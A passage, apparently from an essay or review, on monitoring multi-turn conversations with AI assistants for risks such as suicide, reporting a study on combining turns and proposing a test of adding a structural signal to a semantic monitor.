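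The better evidence supports combining information about meaning from several turns. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which three assistants received the same messages about suicide risk in different forms. They intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they saw each message separately, 50.0% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 87.5% when a single prompt contained them all. That prompt also told the assistants to consider every earlier statement, so the gain can't be attributed to gathering the messages alone. This hardly matters to a designer, since a monitor could do both. OpenAI's safety summaries use a similar idea, and the gains the company reports suggest that it helps with acute risks.

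There is no comparable evidence for adding a structural signal to a semantic one, because Hafez and colleagues combined only structural measures in their robot experiment. A fair test would run a semantic monitor with and without a coupling measure on conversations that people had already labelled for harm and for lost coherence, with thresholds set so that both versions flagged the same share of healthy conversations. The coupling measure would be worth adding if the combined version detected more of the failures.
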